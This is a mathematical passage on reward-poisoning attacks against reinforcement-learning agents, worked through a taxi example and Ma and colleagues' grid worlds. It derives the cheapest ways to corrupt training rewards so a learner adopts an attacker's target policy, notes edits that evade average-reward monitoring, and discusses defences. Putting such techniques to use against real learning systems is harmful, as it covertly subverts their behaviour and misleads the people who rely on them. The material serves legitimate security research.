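Raising the target action's reward by $\delta/2$ and lowering the non-target rewards by $\delta/2$ widens every gap by exactly $\delta$. Raising the margin by $\delta$ therefore adds at most $\frac{\delta}{2}T^{1/\alpha}$ to the norm of the attacker's reward changes, where $T$ is the number of records. In the taxi example, it adds exactly that much. For an attacker who uses a small margin $\varepsilon$, the norm is at most $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}T^{1/\alpha}$ above the lower limit, which no edit reaches.

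The minimum norm of the edit is a convex function of the margin $\varepsilon$, so each further unit of margin adds at least as much to the norm as the one before. For example, the edit halfway between the smallest edits for margins of 1 and 3 has a margin of at least 2, because the constraints are linear, and its norm is at most the average of their norms.

### What the margin buys

The learner may end up with slightly different rewards from the ones the attacker planned, for instance because it adds new records or because the attacker had an outdated copy of the data. Let $\eta$ be the largest error in any fitted reward, and let $D$ be the largest resulting change in any Q-value. In the Bellman equation, a Q-value changes by at most $\eta$ through the immediate reward and by at most $\gamma D$ through the value of the next state. So $D\le\eta+\gamma D$, which gives

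$$D\le\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

A gap is the difference between two Q-values, and in the worst case one of them falls by $D$ while the other rises by $D$. The gap then shrinks by $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$. The target policy remains the only optimal one as long as this is less than $\varepsilon$, that is, if

$$\eta<\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the attack is certain to survive errors below 0.05. With $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is 0.005.

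The factor of two appears wherever a program picks the action with the highest score. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) notes that when a learner scores actions with an imperfect network, a score error of size $\Lambda$ can change the chosen action only in states where the gap is at most $2\Lambda$. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) defines the action gap as the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, and modifies the Bellman equation to widen it so that estimation errors are less likely to change the choice. An attacker can widen the gap by editing the data, which gives the same protection against estimation errors.

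The guarantee is often pessimistic because it allows for a case in which the target action and its rival lead to two different places that the learner never leaves. If every reward on the first route is 0.05 too low and every reward on the second is 0.05 too high, the errors add up to 0.5 in each Q-value when $\gamma=0.9$, which cancels a margin of 1. The taxi's two options are much more closely connected. Its gap at the station is $\frac{10y_1+9y_2}{19}-x_1$, where the coefficients of the two rewards for moving add up to 1, so errors of at most $\eta$ change the gap by at most $2\eta$. With a margin of 1, the attack still succeeds if all errors are below 0.5, which is ten times the guaranteed limit.

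Suppose that, after the attack, the learner records one more hour of unpoisoned data for each of the taxi's four state-action pairs. With $\varepsilon=1$, the poisoned rewards are 0 for staying and 1 for moving. Averaging them with the true rewards of 1 and 0 gives 0.5 for both actions, so they tie. With $\varepsilon=3$, the poisoned rewards are $-1$ and 2, and the averages are 0 and 1. The taxi would still move every hour, with a margin of 1, but the attacker has to change each reward by twice as much.

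### Margins on Q-values and on policy scores

The policy score on which Rakhsha and colleagues place their margin is the average of a policy's rewards, weighted by how often it visits each state:

$$\rho^\pi=\sum_s\mu^\pi(s)\,R(s,\pi(s)),\qquad \mu^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

The weight $\mu^\pi(s)$ is the occupancy of state $s$, with later visits discounted. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancies of all states add up to 1. A policy's score is therefore $1-\gamma$ times its expected discounted reward. The attack must ensure that $\rho^{\pi^\dagger}\ge\rho^\pi+\varepsilon$ for every other policy $\pi$. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), an earlier conference paper, introduced this margin for learners that maximise long-run average reward without discounting.

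As the run times above already assumed, the attacker needs to compare $\pi^\dagger$ only with its neighbour policies. Write $\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}$ for the neighbour that takes the non-target action $a$ in state $s$ and otherwise follows $\pi^\dagger$. Its score is related to the Q-values by the identity

$$\rho^{\pi^\dagger}-\rho^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}=\mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)\,\Big(Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))-Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a)\Big).$$

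Each time the neighbour visits $s$, it deviates once from the target policy and loses the gap in parentheses. Its score falls by this gap multiplied by the discounted frequency of its visits to $s$.

For a policy that differs from the first in several states, there is one such term per state:

$$\rho^{\pi}-\rho^{\pi'}=\sum_s\mu^{\pi'}(s)\Big(Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))-Q^{\pi}(s,\pi'(s))\Big).$$

This more general identity proves that it is enough to compare $\pi^\dagger$ with its neighbours. If every policy visits every state and $\pi^\dagger$ outscores each neighbour by at least $\varepsilon$, then the first identity implies that all the gaps in favour of the target actions are positive. Setting $\pi=\pi^\dagger$ in the second identity then shows that $\pi^\dagger$ outscores every other policy by some amount.

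It remains to show that this amount is at least $\varepsilon$. Take a policy $\pi$ that differs from $\pi^\dagger$ in several states, and apply the second identity to $\pi$ and $\pi^\dagger$ with their roles exchanged:

$$\rho^{\pi^\dagger}-\rho^{\pi}=\sum_s\mu^{\pi^\dagger}(s)\Big(Q^{\pi}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))-Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))\Big).$$

The left-hand side is positive, so at least one term on the right is positive, and switching $\pi$ to the target action in that term's state raises $\pi$'s score. As described earlier, repeating this step leads to a neighbour that scores higher than $\pi$ but at least $\varepsilon$ below $\pi^\dagger$.

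The first identity also translates one margin into the other. A score margin of $\varepsilon$ requires a Q-value gap of at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)}$$

for each non-target pair. Occupancies never exceed 1, so a score margin of $\varepsilon$ is at least as demanding as a Q-value margin of the same size. If the taxi is equally likely to start at either stand, a neighbour that stays at the station has an occupancy there of 1 when it starts at the station and 0.9 when it starts at the airport, or 0.95 on average. A score margin of 1 therefore requires a gap of about 1.05 and a 2-norm cost of about 2.05.

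The score margin and the Q-value margin have very different effects when some states are rare. Suppose the taxi starts one day in a hundred at a depot, leaves for one of the stands straight away and never returns. Any policy then has an occupancy of $0.1\times0.01=0.001$ at the depot. A score margin of 0.1 would require a Q-value gap of 100 between the two roads out of the depot, although this choice hardly affects the taxi's earnings, while a Q-value margin of 0.1 requires a gap of just 0.1. If a policy never visits a state, its choice there has no effect on its score, and no edit can produce a score margin. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) avoids this by adding a 10 per cent chance of a random move to one of the grid worlds that Ma and colleagues had attacked.

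The Q-value margin has the opposite drawback, since it makes the attacker change rewards to create gaps in states that the learner never enters when it follows $\pi^\dagger$. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues require the Q-value margin only in states that the target policy reaches. They also maximise the margin within a limit on the rewards instead of fixing it in advance. For the taxi, if no reward may change by more than $c$, the largest possible margin is $2c-1$, so the attack is impossible unless $c$ exceeds 0.5.

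The score margin requires a larger change to the rewards, but its guarantee doesn't weaken as the discount factor approaches 1. A score is a weighted average of rewards, so reward errors of at most $\eta$ change it by at most $\eta$, and $\pi^\dagger$ remains the only optimal policy if $\eta<\varepsilon/2$. For the taxi, a Q-value margin of 1 amounts to a score margin of 0.95, which guarantees that the attack survives errors below 0.475, close to the true limit of 0.5.

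### When the learner expects an attack

An optimal attack usually leaves some neighbour policies exactly $\varepsilon$ behind the target policy, because a wider gap would require a larger change to the rewards. Banihashem and colleagues use this to design a defence against attacks that minimise the 2-norm of the reward change subject to a score margin. Their learner chooses the policy with the best worst-case score over all the original reward tables that such an attack could have turned into the observed rewards.

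The learner doesn't know the attacker's margin and has to assume an upper limit for it. If the limit is at least as large as the margin, the defence works as well as if the learner knew the margin, because the learner can infer it from the smallest gap in the poisoned data. If the limit is too low, the learner treats the data as clean and adopts the target policy. In a navigation task with nine states, the target policy had a true score of $-0.26$ and the best policy 0.45, and the defence improved considerably on the target policy whenever the limit was high enough.

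Assuming a very high limit is also risky, because the learner may then abandon the best policy even when its data is clean. The attacker can defeat the defence by choosing a margin above the learner's limit, if it can make the larger edit this requires. Random noise added after the attack also weakens the defence, because the gaps then no longer equal the margin exactly.

### How the norm spreads an edit over the records

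The reduced program uses one shift $\psi(s,a)$ for all the records of a pair, which never makes the edit larger. The earlier edit, for example, adds 3 to one of the three records of waiting at the airport. Moving the 3 to either of the other two records changes neither the pair's average reward nor the norm, since the norm ignores the order of the numbers. The average of these three edits adds 1 to every record. By the triangle inequality, the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms, so this even edit is no larger than the original. The same argument works for any number of records and any $\alpha\ge1$.

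For $\alpha$ strictly between 1 and $\infty$, an uneven edit is always larger than the even one. Under the 1-norm, the two are the same size as long as no two changes within the pair have opposite signs, so the attacker can put the whole change into one record. Under the $\infty$-norm, the attacker can distribute a pair's change unevenly without making the overall edit larger if some other pair requires a larger shift.

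Shifting all $n$ records of a pair by $\psi$ has size $n|\psi|$ in the 1-norm, $\sqrt n\,|\psi|$ in the 2-norm and $|\psi|$ in the $\infty$-norm. The 1-norm therefore gives the attacker a reason to avoid editing pairs with many records, while the $\infty$-norm does not depend on the number of records. So far the taxi's data set has had one record per pair. A driver who knows that staying pays better would produce less balanced data, such as 100 records of staying and one of moving at each stand. With these counts, the smallest edits for $\varepsilon=1$ are as follows.

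| Norm | Poisoned reward for staying | Poisoned reward for moving | Records changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 1 | 2 | 2 of 202 | 4 |
| 2-norm | 0.98 | 1.98 | 202 of 202 | 2.81 |
| $\infty$-norm | 0 | 1 | 202 of 202 | 1 |

All three edits give moving a margin of 1. Under the 1-norm, the attacker leaves the staying records unchanged, because lowering their average by 1 at either stand would take a total change of 100. Under the 2-norm, it lowers them slightly. Under the $\infty$-norm, it changes every record by 1, for a total change of 202.

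The best norm depends on what limits the attacker. If somebody inspects the data for unusual values, the largest single change matters most. If the attacker pays for each unit of reward it alters, for example by buying fake clicks, the total change matters. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* recommends the $\infty$-norm for attacks on a learner that plans from fixed rewards, and the 1-norm for a learner that keeps collecting data, where the changes add up over time. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises existing attacks on fixed data sets for using rigid local constraints, which it considers inefficient. A limit on each record's change is one such constraint, and the taxi's total of 202 instead of 4 shows how inefficient it can be.

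### Why the 1-norm does not minimise the number of edits

With one record for each pair and $\varepsilon=1$, many edits of the taxi data have the minimum 1-norm of 4, including the first four in this table.

| Edit | Rewards changed | 1-norm | 2-norm | $\infty$-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying $-1$ and moving $+1$ at both stands | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Staying $-2$ at both stands | 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
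| Moving $+2$ at both stands | 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Leaving the station $+3.8$, staying at the airport $-0.2$ | 2 | 4 | 3.81 | 3.8 |
| Leaving the station $+4.22$ | 1 | 4.22 | 4.22 | 4.22 |

Any weighted average of the first four edits is also optimal under the 1-norm. For example, the first edit is the average of the second and third. Under either the 2-norm or the $\infty$-norm, only the first edit is optimal.

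The last edit changes only one reward. Changing a reward for staying affects only the constraint for that stand, so a single edit has to raise a reward for moving. If the attacker raises the reward for leaving the station to $y_1$ and changes nothing else, the constraints become

$$\frac{10\,y_1}{19}-1\ge1,\qquad\frac{9\,y_1}{19}-1\ge1.$$

The second is stricter and requires $y_1\ge38/9\approx4.22$. A single edit is therefore enough, but its 1-norm exceeds the optimum of 4, which requires at least two edits.

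People often use the 1-norm to find solutions with few changes, and Ma and colleagues obtained very sparse attacks with it in their grid worlds. Sparse solutions exist in general because the reduced attack is a linear program with $|S|(|A|-1)$ inequalities. Some optimal solution therefore lies at a corner of the feasible set and changes at most as many pairs as there are inequalities. The attacker can then put each pair's change into a single record, so the taxi attack needs at most two edits. A solver that follows the edges of the feasible set from corner to corner finds such a solution, but one that moves through the interior may return a mixture of optimal solutions that changes more records.

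An attacker who wants the fewest edits has to minimise the number of changed records directly, and this number, like the cost for $\alpha<1$, is not convex. A straightforward search would try subsets of records, and the number of subsets doubles with every record added.

### Estimating the cost in advance

The attacker can estimate the cost from the original data before solving the program. Let $Q^0$ be the Q-table that the learner would compute from the original rewards. Ma and colleagues define

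$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\max_s\Big[\max_{a\ne\pi^\dagger(s)}Q^0(s,a)-Q^0(s,\pi^\dagger(s))+\varepsilon\Big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This is the largest amount by which any state falls short of the required margin. They proved that the size of the smallest edit lies between two multiples of it:

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\Big(\min_{s,a}N(s,a)\Big)^{1/\alpha}\ \le\ \lVert\mathbf r^*-\mathbf r^0\rVert_\alpha\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\,T^{1/\alpha}.$$

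Here $\mathbf r^*$ is the optimal list of poisoned rewards and $N(s,a)$ is the number of records for a pair.

The upper bound comes from an attack that raises the Q-value of every target pair by $\Delta(\varepsilon)/2$ and lowers all the others by the same amount, which gives every state the required margin. The Bellman equation then gives the rewards that produce these Q-values, as in the proof of feasibility. Each reward equals a Q-value minus $\gamma$ times an average of the largest Q-values in the next states, so it changes by at most $(1+\gamma)\Delta(\varepsilon)/2$. Applying this limit to all $T$ records gives the bound.

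The lower bound comes from the state with the largest shortfall. To close it, the attacker must change at least one of the two Q-values involved by at least $\Delta(\varepsilon)/2$. Reward changes of at most $\eta$ move Q-values by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, so the fitted reward of some pair must change by at least $(1-\gamma)\Delta(\varepsilon)/2$, and that pair has at least $\min_{s,a}N(s,a)$ records.

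For the taxi with $\varepsilon=1$, staying is originally better by 1, so $\Delta(\varepsilon)=2$. With $\gamma=0.9$, four records and one record per pair, the bounds for the 2-norm are

$$\tfrac12\cdot0.1\cdot2\cdot1=0.1\ \le\ 2\ \le\ 3.8=\tfrac12\cdot1.9\cdot2\cdot\sqrt4.$$

The upper bound is about twice the true cost, while the lower bound is a twentieth of it. The ratio between them grows with the discount factor, from 38 in this example to 398 with $\gamma=0.99$. The bounds are more useful for predicting how the cost grows with the size of the data set. For a fixed $\Delta(\varepsilon)$, the upper bound is proportional to $T$ in the 1-norm and to $\sqrt T$ in the 2-norm, and it doesn't depend on $T$ in the $\infty$-norm.

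The edit that widens all the gaps at once gives another upper bound. Evaluate the target policy on the original rewards, and let $G$ be the largest amount by which any of its gaps falls short of $\varepsilon$. Raising all target rewards by $G/2$ and lowering all the others by $G/2$ is an edit of norm $\frac G2T^{1/\alpha}$. For the taxi, $G$ is 2, and the bound equals the true minimum in all three norms. In other problems $G$ can be much larger than $\Delta(\varepsilon)$, because it is computed as if the learner returned to the target policy after deviating from it, even where that policy performs very badly. The attacker can compute both bounds and use the smaller one.

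*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* derives a similar upper bound by leaving the target rewards unchanged and lowering each non-target reward just enough to create the margin. For the taxi, this lowers both rewards for staying by 2. The edit has size 4 in the 1-norm, which is optimal, but 2.83 in the 2-norm and 2 in the $\infty$-norm, where the smallest sufficient edits have sizes 2 and 1.

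### Cost relative to the size of the rewards

The size of an attack is best judged relative to the size of the original rewards. In one of the grid worlds, where an agent walks through a small maze, Ma and colleagues report that the change to the rewards has a 2-norm of about 2.64, while the original rewards have a norm of 21.61. By this measure, the attack changes the rewards by 12 per cent.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Ma and colleagues' paper objected that the ratio of the edit's norm to the rewards' norm depends on an arbitrary choice. Adding the same constant $c$ to every reward raises every Q-value by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the gaps, the learner's policy and the best edit stay the same, but the norm of the rewards changes. The taxi's original rewards have a 2-norm of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so an edit of size 2 is 141 per cent of that norm. If every reward were 100 higher, the norm would be about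 201 and the same edit would be 1 per cent of it.

The reviewer proposed subtracting the mean reward first:

$$\frac{\lVert\mathbf r-\mathbf r^0\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf r^0-\operatorname{mean}(\mathbf r^0)\rVert}.$$

For the taxi this ratio is 2, whatever constant the attacker or the learner adds. The argument requires a process that never ends. If an episode stopped at a goal, a bonus for every step would make longer routes more attractive and could change the best policy. In the grid world the agent stays at the goal forever and keeps receiving rewards, so the argument applies.

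Centring the rewards makes little difference to the grid-world result. The data set has 72 records, one for each of four actions in 18 states. Only one combination of rewards fits the norms that Ma and colleagues report: four of $-10$, 63 of $-1$, one of 2 and four of 0. Their mean is about $-1.4$, and subtracting it reduces the norm to about 18.0, which raises the ratio from 12 to 15 per cent.

The reviewer also pointed out that a small ratio can hide one large change among many unchanged rewards. This also happens in the grid world, where the attack raises a single reward by 2.139, more than twice the usual step penalty of 1. Centring doesn't solve this, because the four penalties of $-10$ account for about nine-tenths of the squared centred norm. Without them, the same edit would give a ratio several times as large.

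## Which state-action pairs must the attacker change?

A successful attack creates a gap of at least $\varepsilon$ between the target action and every other action. Each gap is a weighted sum of the fitted rewards, and the weights determine which rewards the attacker can use to widen it. Most gaps depend on many rewards, and no single state-action pair is indispensable. The smallest edit never needs to raise a non-target reward, but it may raise or lower a target reward.

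### How much each reward counts

Write $g(s,a)$ for the gap between the target action in state $s$ and another action $a$. In the reduced program, $g(s,a)=V^\dagger(s)-R(s,a)-\gamma\hat P(s,a)\cdot V^\dagger$. Let $M=(I-\gamma P^\dagger)^{-1}$ be the matrix of discounted visits from the same program. Substituting $V^\dagger=MR^\dagger$ gives

$$g(s,a)=\sum_{s'}w_{s,a}(s')\,R^\dagger(s')-R(s,a),\qquad w_{s,a}(s')=M(s,s')-\gamma\sum_{s''}\hat P(s''\mid s,a)\,M(s'',s').$$

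A non-target reward $R(s,a)$ therefore has weight $-1$ in its own gap and no effect on any other. In that gap, the weight of the target reward at $s'$ is the number of times the learner visits $s'$ if it follows the target policy from $s$, minus the number of visits if it takes action $a$ first and then returns to the target policy.

For each gap, the weights of the target rewards add up to 1. A learner that follows the target policy makes $1/(1-\gamma)$ discounted visits in total, which is 1 more than the $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ it makes after a one-step detour. At the taxi's station, for instance, the weights are $10/19$ for the reward for leaving the station and $9/19$ for the reward for leaving the airport.

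Individual weights can be negative. Suppose again that the taxi sometimes starts at a depot with one road to each stand, and that the target policy takes the road to the station and then always moves. Taking this road leads to 4.74 discounted visits to the station and 4.26 to the airport. Taking the other road swaps the two numbers. In the gap between the roads, the reward for leaving the station has a weight of $9/19\approx0.47$, and the reward for leaving the airport has a weight of $-9/19$. The target reward at the depot has a weight of 1, so the three weights sum to 1. Raising the reward for leaving the airport helps the attack at both stands but hurts it at the depot.

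Weights can also be much larger than 1. If the target policy takes the learner to a state where it stays forever, and the detour keeps it away, the reward in that state can have a weight of nearly $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 with the taxi's discount factor. Changing that reward then has far more effect than making the same change to the reward at the point where the learner makes its choice.

### Which way the cheapest edit moves the rewards

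Raising a non-target reward narrows one gap and widens none, so an attacker minimising the norm of the edit has no reason to do it. Lowering one widens its own gap, but the attacker needs to lower it only until that gap reaches $\varepsilon$. For any finite $\alpha\ge1$, an optimal edit therefore lowers a non-target reward only where the constraint is tight, meaning that the gap equals $\varepsilon$, because otherwise a smaller reduction would satisfy the constraint and give a smaller norm. Under the $\infty$-norm, an optimal edit may contain unnecessary changes, but removing them leaves the edit optimal, so some optimal edit has the same pattern.

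Target rewards have no such rule. The attacker raises a target reward if raising it would mostly widen the gaps that are hard to widen, and lowers it if raising it would mostly narrow them.

Under the 2-norm, the optimal changes to the recorded rewards add up to zero. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the gaps unchanged, so the attacker can subtract the average change from every reward without affecting the learner's policy. Unless the average change is already zero, this reduces the sum of the squared changes. The optimal edit therefore leaves the average recorded reward unchanged, and someone who monitors only that average would notice nothing. If the optimal edit changes anything, it raises some rewards and lowers others.

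### Attacks from one side

An attacker can also succeed with changes in one direction only. If it may not touch the target rewards, it can solve for each non-target pair separately, as noted earlier. It lowers each non-target reward by the shortfall of its gap,

$$\chi(s,a)=\big[\varepsilon-g^0(s,a)\big]_+,$$

where $g^0$ is the gap under the original rewards. No smaller reduction would be enough for any pair, so this edit is the best of its kind in every norm. Rakhsha and colleagues derived the same solution for a margin on policy scores, where the shortfall of a score has to be divided by the neighbour policy's occupancy of the state. Their program for four states took about 0.0003 seconds to solve this way, compared with 0.011 seconds when the attacker could change all rewards.

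For the taxi, both gaps are originally $-1$, so with $\varepsilon=1$ both shortfalls are 2. The attacker lowers each of the two rewards for staying by 2, a change with a 2-norm of 2.83.

The attacker can instead leave the non-target rewards unchanged and raise every target reward by the same amount $\delta$. Because the weights in each gap add up to 1, every gap widens by $\delta$, and the attack succeeds once $\delta$ equals the largest shortfall. For the taxi, the attacker raises both rewards for moving by 2, an edit whose Euclidean norm is again 2.83. The optimal edit is the average of these two edits and has norm 2.

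These two constructions work for any data set that covers every pair, provided that the attacker can record any reward. An attacker who has no access to some target pair can lower non-target rewards instead, and one who has no access to some non-target pair can raise target rewards, so no single pair is indispensable. But for each gap that starts below $\varepsilon$, the attacker must change at least one reward that has a non-zero weight in that gap. These rewards can be few. For example, in a state that the learner can never leave, the gaps depend only on the rewards in that state.

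Attacks that only lower non-target rewards can require large changes. Rakhsha and colleagues compared them with unrestricted edits on a chain of four states, where the attacker wanted the learner always to go right. They varied the reward in the first state from $-5$ to 5 and the margin from 0 to 1. The unrestricted edits could be much smaller than the restricted ones, whichever norm they minimised.

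Leaving the target action's reward unchanged helps the attacker when the learner keeps collecting data. Such a learner soon takes the target action nearly every time, so an attacker who has to alter that action's reward must do so at nearly every step. In a second experiment, Rakhsha and colleagues attacked UCRL, an algorithm that explores its environment while limiting how much reward it loses. When they edited only non-target rewards, the average change per step fell towards zero as the learner settled on the target policy, whereas with unrestricted edits the total change kept growing in proportion to time. For the same reason, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues keep the target rewards fixed in every state that the target policy visits. A batch learner reads each record once, so its attacker has no comparable reason to leave the target rewards unchanged.

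### Conditions for an optimal edit

For the 2-norm, a short list of conditions tells the attacker whether an edit is the cheapest. As before, $\psi(s,a)$ is the shift in the rewards of a pair and $N(s,a)$ is the number of its records. An edit is optimal if and only if every gap is at least $\varepsilon$ and there is a number $\lambda(s,a)\ge0$ for each non-target pair, equal to zero unless $g(s,a)=\varepsilon$, such that

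$$
\begin{aligned}
N(s,a)\,\psi(s,a)&=-\lambda(s,a) &&\text{for non-target pairs},\\
N(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))\,\psi(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))&=\sum_{s,\,a\ne\pi^\dagger(s)}\lambda(s,a)\,w_{s,a}(s') &&\text{for target pairs}.
\end{aligned}
$$

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints. They are sufficient here because the objective is convex, and necessary because the constraints are linear. The multiplier $\lambda(s,a)$ is the rate at which half the squared norm of the edit grows as the attacker raises the required margin for that pair alone.

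For the taxi, setting $\lambda=1$ for both staying actions meets the conditions. The rewards for staying fall by 1, and each reward for moving rises by $\frac{10}{19}+\frac{9}{19}=1$. The same equations explain the earlier 2-norm result for a driver with 100 records of staying and one of moving at each stand, where $\lambda$ is about 1.98 for both staying actions. Each reward for moving rises by 1.98, while the rewards for staying fall by only $1.98/100\approx0.02$, because the attacker must change 100 records to lower the average.

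Banihashem and colleagues proved a version of this result for attacks with a score margin and one reward for each pair. Let $\mu^\pi$ be the list of occupancies of all state-action pairs under policy $\pi$, and let $\Theta$ be the set of non-target pairs whose neighbour policy scores exactly $\varepsilon$ less than the target policy on the poisoned rewards $R$. Their lemma states that $R$ is the optimal poisoning of an original reward table $R^0$ if and only if

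$$R-R^0=\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\Big(\mu^{\pi^\dagger}-\mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}\Big)\qquad\text{for some }\alpha_{s,a}\ge0.$$

To keep a neighbouring policy at least $\varepsilon$ behind the target policy, the attacker adds reward to the state-action pairs that the target visits more often than the neighbour does, and subtracts reward from those it visits less often. If there are several such neighbours, the attacker sums these changes, each multiplied by its own non-negative factor. Neighbours that end up more than $\varepsilon$ behind do not affect the edit.

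The difference in occupancy $\mu^{\pi^\dagger}-\mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}$ points in the same direction as the vector of weights in the gap $g(s,a)$, including the $-1$ for the non-target reward. It equals that vector multiplied by $\mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)$, the neighbour's occupancy of state $s$. This is because, for any rewards, the target policy's score minus the neighbour's equals $g(s,a)\,\mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)$. Both sides of this equation are linear in the rewards, so their coefficients must be equal.

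Under the 1-norm, the multipliers limit which pairs the attacker can change. Each pair has a sum, over the gap constraints, of the multiplier times the pair's weight in the corresponding gap. At an optimum, the absolute value of this sum is at most the pair's number of records, and the attacker changes only pairs for which the two are equal. If a single constraint is tight, the attacker can put the whole edit into the pair with the largest absolute weight per record. In the taxi problem with one record per pair, the sums are $-1$ for both staying actions and 1 for both moving actions. All four pairs reach the limit, which is why many different edits tie for the smallest 1-norm.

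### A maze with a short, costly route

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on two grid worlds. The first is the maze with 18 states in which their attack raises one reward by 2.139. An agent starts in cell S and moves left, right, up or down to reach the terminal cell G. If it walks into a wall, it stays where it is. Entering an ordinary cell gives a reward of $-1$, entering a penalised cell $-10$, and entering the terminal cell 2. After reaching the terminal cell, the agent stays there and receives 0 for every further action.

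The best policy takes a long route around the penalised cells, but the attacker wants the agent to take a shorter route through two of them. Ma and colleagues set the target actions to follow the shorter route in the states along it and kept the originally optimal action in every other state. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the successful attack raises rewards along the short route and lowers them along the long one, with larger changes nearer the start.

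The published results fit a simple layout in which the two routes separate at a fork and meet again in the last cell before the terminal cell. From the fork, the short route reaches the terminal cell in four steps, the first two of which enter penalised cells, and the long route takes twelve. With a discount factor of 0.9, the original rewards make the short route worth $-18.35$ from the fork and the long route $-6.23$, so the attacker must make up the difference of 12.12 plus the margin of 0.1.

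If the choice at the fork is the only tight constraint, an attacker minimizing the 2-norm changes each reward in proportion to its weight in the value gap between the actions there.

| Reward | Weight in the gap at the fork | 2-norm edit | 1-norm edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, towards the short route | 1 | $+0.57$ | 0 |
| First penalised cell, onwards | 0.9 | $+0.52$ | 0 |
| Second penalised cell, onwards | 0.81 | $+0.46$ | 0 |
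| Last cell before the terminal, onwards | 0.42 | $+0.24$ | 0 |
| Terminal cell, "up" | 3.74 | $+2.14$ | $+3.27$ |
| Fork, towards the long route | $-1$ | $-0.57$ | 0 |
| Ten cells on the long route, onwards | $-0.9$ to $-0.35$ | $-0.52$ to $-0.20$ | 0 |

This calculation reproduces the total 2-norm cost of 2.64 and the change of 2.139 at the terminal cell. The ten cells in the last row show that an optimal edit can lower target rewards. The target policy would continue along the long route if the agent were ever on it, but every reward on that route makes the wrong turn at the fork more attractive.

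Changing the reward at the terminal cell affects the comparison between the routes even though both end there. The target action in that cell is "up", which leaves the agent where it is, so the agent can collect the reward for it at every later step. Raising that reward therefore makes it more valuable to reach the cell early. An agent on the short route arrives after four steps and makes $0.9^4/0.1\approx6.56$ discounted visits, while an agent on the long route arrives after twelve steps and makes only 2.82. The difference is the weight of 3.74, by far the largest in the gap.

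Ma and colleagues found that the optimal 1-norm edit raises the reward for going up in the terminal cell by 3.27 and leaves the other 71 records unchanged. This increase equals the required change in the gap divided by the weight, $12.22/3.74\approx3.27$. By comparison, the original rewards have a 1-norm of 105. After the edit, the agent accepts two penalties of $-10$ because doing so lets it start collecting the new reward eight steps sooner.

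One-sided attacks would need much larger edits here. An attacker limited to non-target rewards would have to lower the reward for taking the long route at the fork by 12.22, more than four times the 2-norm of the optimal edit. An attacker who raised all 18 target rewards equally would have to raise each by at least 12.22, which gives a 2-norm of about 52. In the taxi example, the 2-norm of both one-sided attacks is only 41 per cent above the optimum, because no reward there has a weight above 1.

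The terminal-cell edit also depends on the planner continuing to count rewards after the agent arrives. If the learner instead assigned the terminal cell a fixed value of zero and ignored records from it, the edit would have no effect, and the attacker would have to change the rewards along the two routes.

### Two goals, and targets that do not matter

The second grid world has two terminal cells, G1 and G2. Entering G1 gives a reward of 1 and entering G2 gives 2, but G2 is further away and each step on the way gives -1, so the original best policy leads to G1. The attacker wants the agent to go to G2. Ma and colleagues again used one record per pair and a margin of 0.1.

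| | Maze with penalised cells | Grid with two goals |
|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs | 72 | 124 |
| 2-norm of the original rewards | 21.61 | 11.09 |
| 2-norm of the optimal edit | 2.64 | 0.38 |
| 1-norm of the original rewards | 105 | 121 |
| 1-norm of the optimal edit | 3.27 | 1.05 |
| Pairs changed under the 1-norm | 1 | 12 |

The attack on the second grid is smaller in both norms, but under the 1-norm it changes twelve pairs, compared with one on the first grid. This is probably because the attacker has to break ties in more states. The program requires a margin in every state, including those where the choice of action doesn't affect the route the attacker cares about.

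The clearest ties are in terminal cells, where all four actions earn the same reward and leave the agent in the same place. The attacker must change the rewards there by at least 0.1 in the 1-norm to put the target action ahead. In the first maze this needs no extra change, because the edit that makes the short route attractive also breaks the tie. With two terminal cells, at least 0.2 of the total change of 1.05 goes towards breaking ties between actions that have the same effect. Ties are also common elsewhere in a grid, because going up and then right often takes as long as going right and then up. The twelve changes average 0.09, close to the margin of 0.1, as expected if most of them only break ties.

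Target actions in cells away from the intended route can also make the attack harder. If the attacker makes G2 more attractive, an agent near G1 may prefer to turn round and head for G2. But the target policy still prescribes going to G1 from some of those cells, so the attacker may have to make further changes to prevent this.

In the taxi example, both stands are equally valuable after the attack that swaps the rewards of 0 and 1, so the two roads out of the depot tie if their rewards are equal. Suppose the data contain one record of reward 0 for each road. If the attacker also requires a margin of 1 at the depot, the optimal 2-norm cost rises from 2 to 2.10. The attacker raises the reward for the road to the station by 0.41 and lowers the reward for the other road by 0.41. It also raises the reward for leaving the station by 1.19 but the reward for leaving the airport by only 0.81, because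 that reward has a negative weight at the depot.

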